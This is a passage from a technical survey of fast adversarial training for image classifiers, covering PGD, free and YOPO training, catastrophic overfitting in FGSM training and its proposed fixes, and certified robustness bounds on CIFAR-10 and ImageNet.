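| PGD, 3 steps | 3 | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 8, shared with weight updates | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
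| YOPO, 3 rounds of 5 updates | 3, shared with weight updates | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO, 5 rounds of 3 updates | 5, shared with weight updates | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO with five rounds matches 10-step PGD in less than a fifth of the time. Its accuracy advantage over free training is less certain, because Shafahi and colleagues also reached 48.0% using free training with ten repetitions on the same kind of network and with the same batch size. YOPO with one image update per round is essentially free training with delayed weight updates.

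### Catastrophic overfitting

The option that needs the least computation is to train on FGSM examples alone, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that this could fail completely against PGD. Their large CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0% under PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that the failure happens suddenly. The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses its robustness to PGD within a single pass through the data. They named this catastrophic overfitting, and found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball could prevent it. All the CIFAR-10 networks below use the same techniques for faster training, with a budget of 8/255:

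| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0% | 12 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In this table, FGSM training with a random start is 4.6 percentage points behind PGD training, so Wong and colleagues' claim that it is as effective holds only against the older published PGD result of 45.8%. Much of the speed-up came from a faster learning-rate schedule and 16-bit arithmetic. With both changes, even 7-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for FGSM training.

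Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around it. At the collapse, around the 23rd pass through the data, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM was solving the inner problem almost as well as PGD.

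The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where the cause could be seen. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Its ReLUs were mostly off on clean images, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The second hidden unit of the example network, which FGSM misses, behaves similarly.

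That network also shows how FGSM training can reward a change that makes a network more vulnerable. Multiplying the output weights by ten cuts the loss at the input FGSM produces from 0.55 to 0.05, but raises the loss at the worst input from 1.24 to 9.0.

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the ball instead of only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety of perturbations was not the reason. They argue that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. The random start also stopped working at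 a budget of 10/255.

Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. Unlike the penalties of Drucker and LeCun, it constrains the gradient's direction but not its size. It prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 budget they tried, up to 32/255, but it needs double backpropagation and made training about three times slower.

### Fixes from 2025 and 2026

Catastrophic overfitting still has no agreed explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes when catastrophic overfitting occurs. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to recognise. In its tests, penalising large weights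 did not prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping them only partly helped. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists a 2025 fix called label information elimination. The name suggests that it addresses a known weakness of FGSM training. The attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches and found that robustness collapsed over about 75 batches. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

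This suggests that the network drifts into the collapse even though doing so barely lowers the training loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run fits this explanation less well, because accuracy on FGSM images doubled within one pass through the data. Training may favour the collapsed state once the network reaches it, even if the loss changes little on the way there.

Pan's fix checks accuracy under 10-step PGD after each pass through the data and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped too far. The training loss also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. None of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the reset, compared with half without it. Resetting to the average failed under plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so the reset is not enough by itself.

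Pan's measurements also show that a weak test can easily miss the collapse. Accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. The only early warning was that the FGSM and PGD directions diverged over the 200 to 300 batches beforehand.

### How robust trained networks are now

Pan's CIFAR-10 networks average 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. This is the best result among fast methods, and it beats the 44.0% that the much larger network from Mądry's group scored under AutoAttack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a much higher 74% under AutoAttack at the same budget, with about 94% on unaltered images, using a very large network and extra training images from a generative model.

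ImageNet is harder because it has 1,000 classes and larger images. The early results below come from Wong and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues, who each used four GPUs, though not the same model of GPU:

| Training and network | Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 |
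| Free, 4 repetitions, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 |
| Free, 4 repetitions, ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 64.4% | 36.0% | About 120 |
| PGD, 2 steps, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 |

By 2024, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed ImageNet networks with around 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and nearly 80% on unaltered images. These were large transformers that used far more computation than any network in the table.

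More computation improves robustness, but with diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that CIFAR-10 robustness at 8/255 would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some perturbed images no longer match their labels. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the ℓ∞ budget, which is large enough to change what a small image shows.

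Another limit is that some of the flatness created by PGD training does not generalise to new images. The gap that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between input gradients on training and test images remains even after this training. Shrinking the images is not a good remedy, because on their 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, PGD training on the full-size images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than training on smaller copies.

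### What certified bounds add

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

Exact verification is possible for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and checked them at 0.1 with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. The FGSM-trained network had 97.5% accuracy under PGD and 96.8% verified accuracy. The PGD-trained network had 97.7% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% verified accuracy. This is strong evidence that FGSM training can produce real robustness rather than masked gradients, at least on easy data. Verification at a budget of 0.3 was too large a calculation to finish in a reasonable time.

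Randomised smoothing, which scales to larger networks, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. The probability that a noisy copy receives a given label can change only gradually as the image changes. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that certified 12% accuracy on ImageNet for an ℓ2 budget of 3. Moving every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 2 grey levels gives an ℓ2 change of about 3.04, so this is close to a guarantee for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. FGSM-trained networks kept 43% accuracy under PGD at that budget. The 12% and 43% figures come from different networks, and the ℓ2 ball also contains many perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so the difference overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a guarantee.
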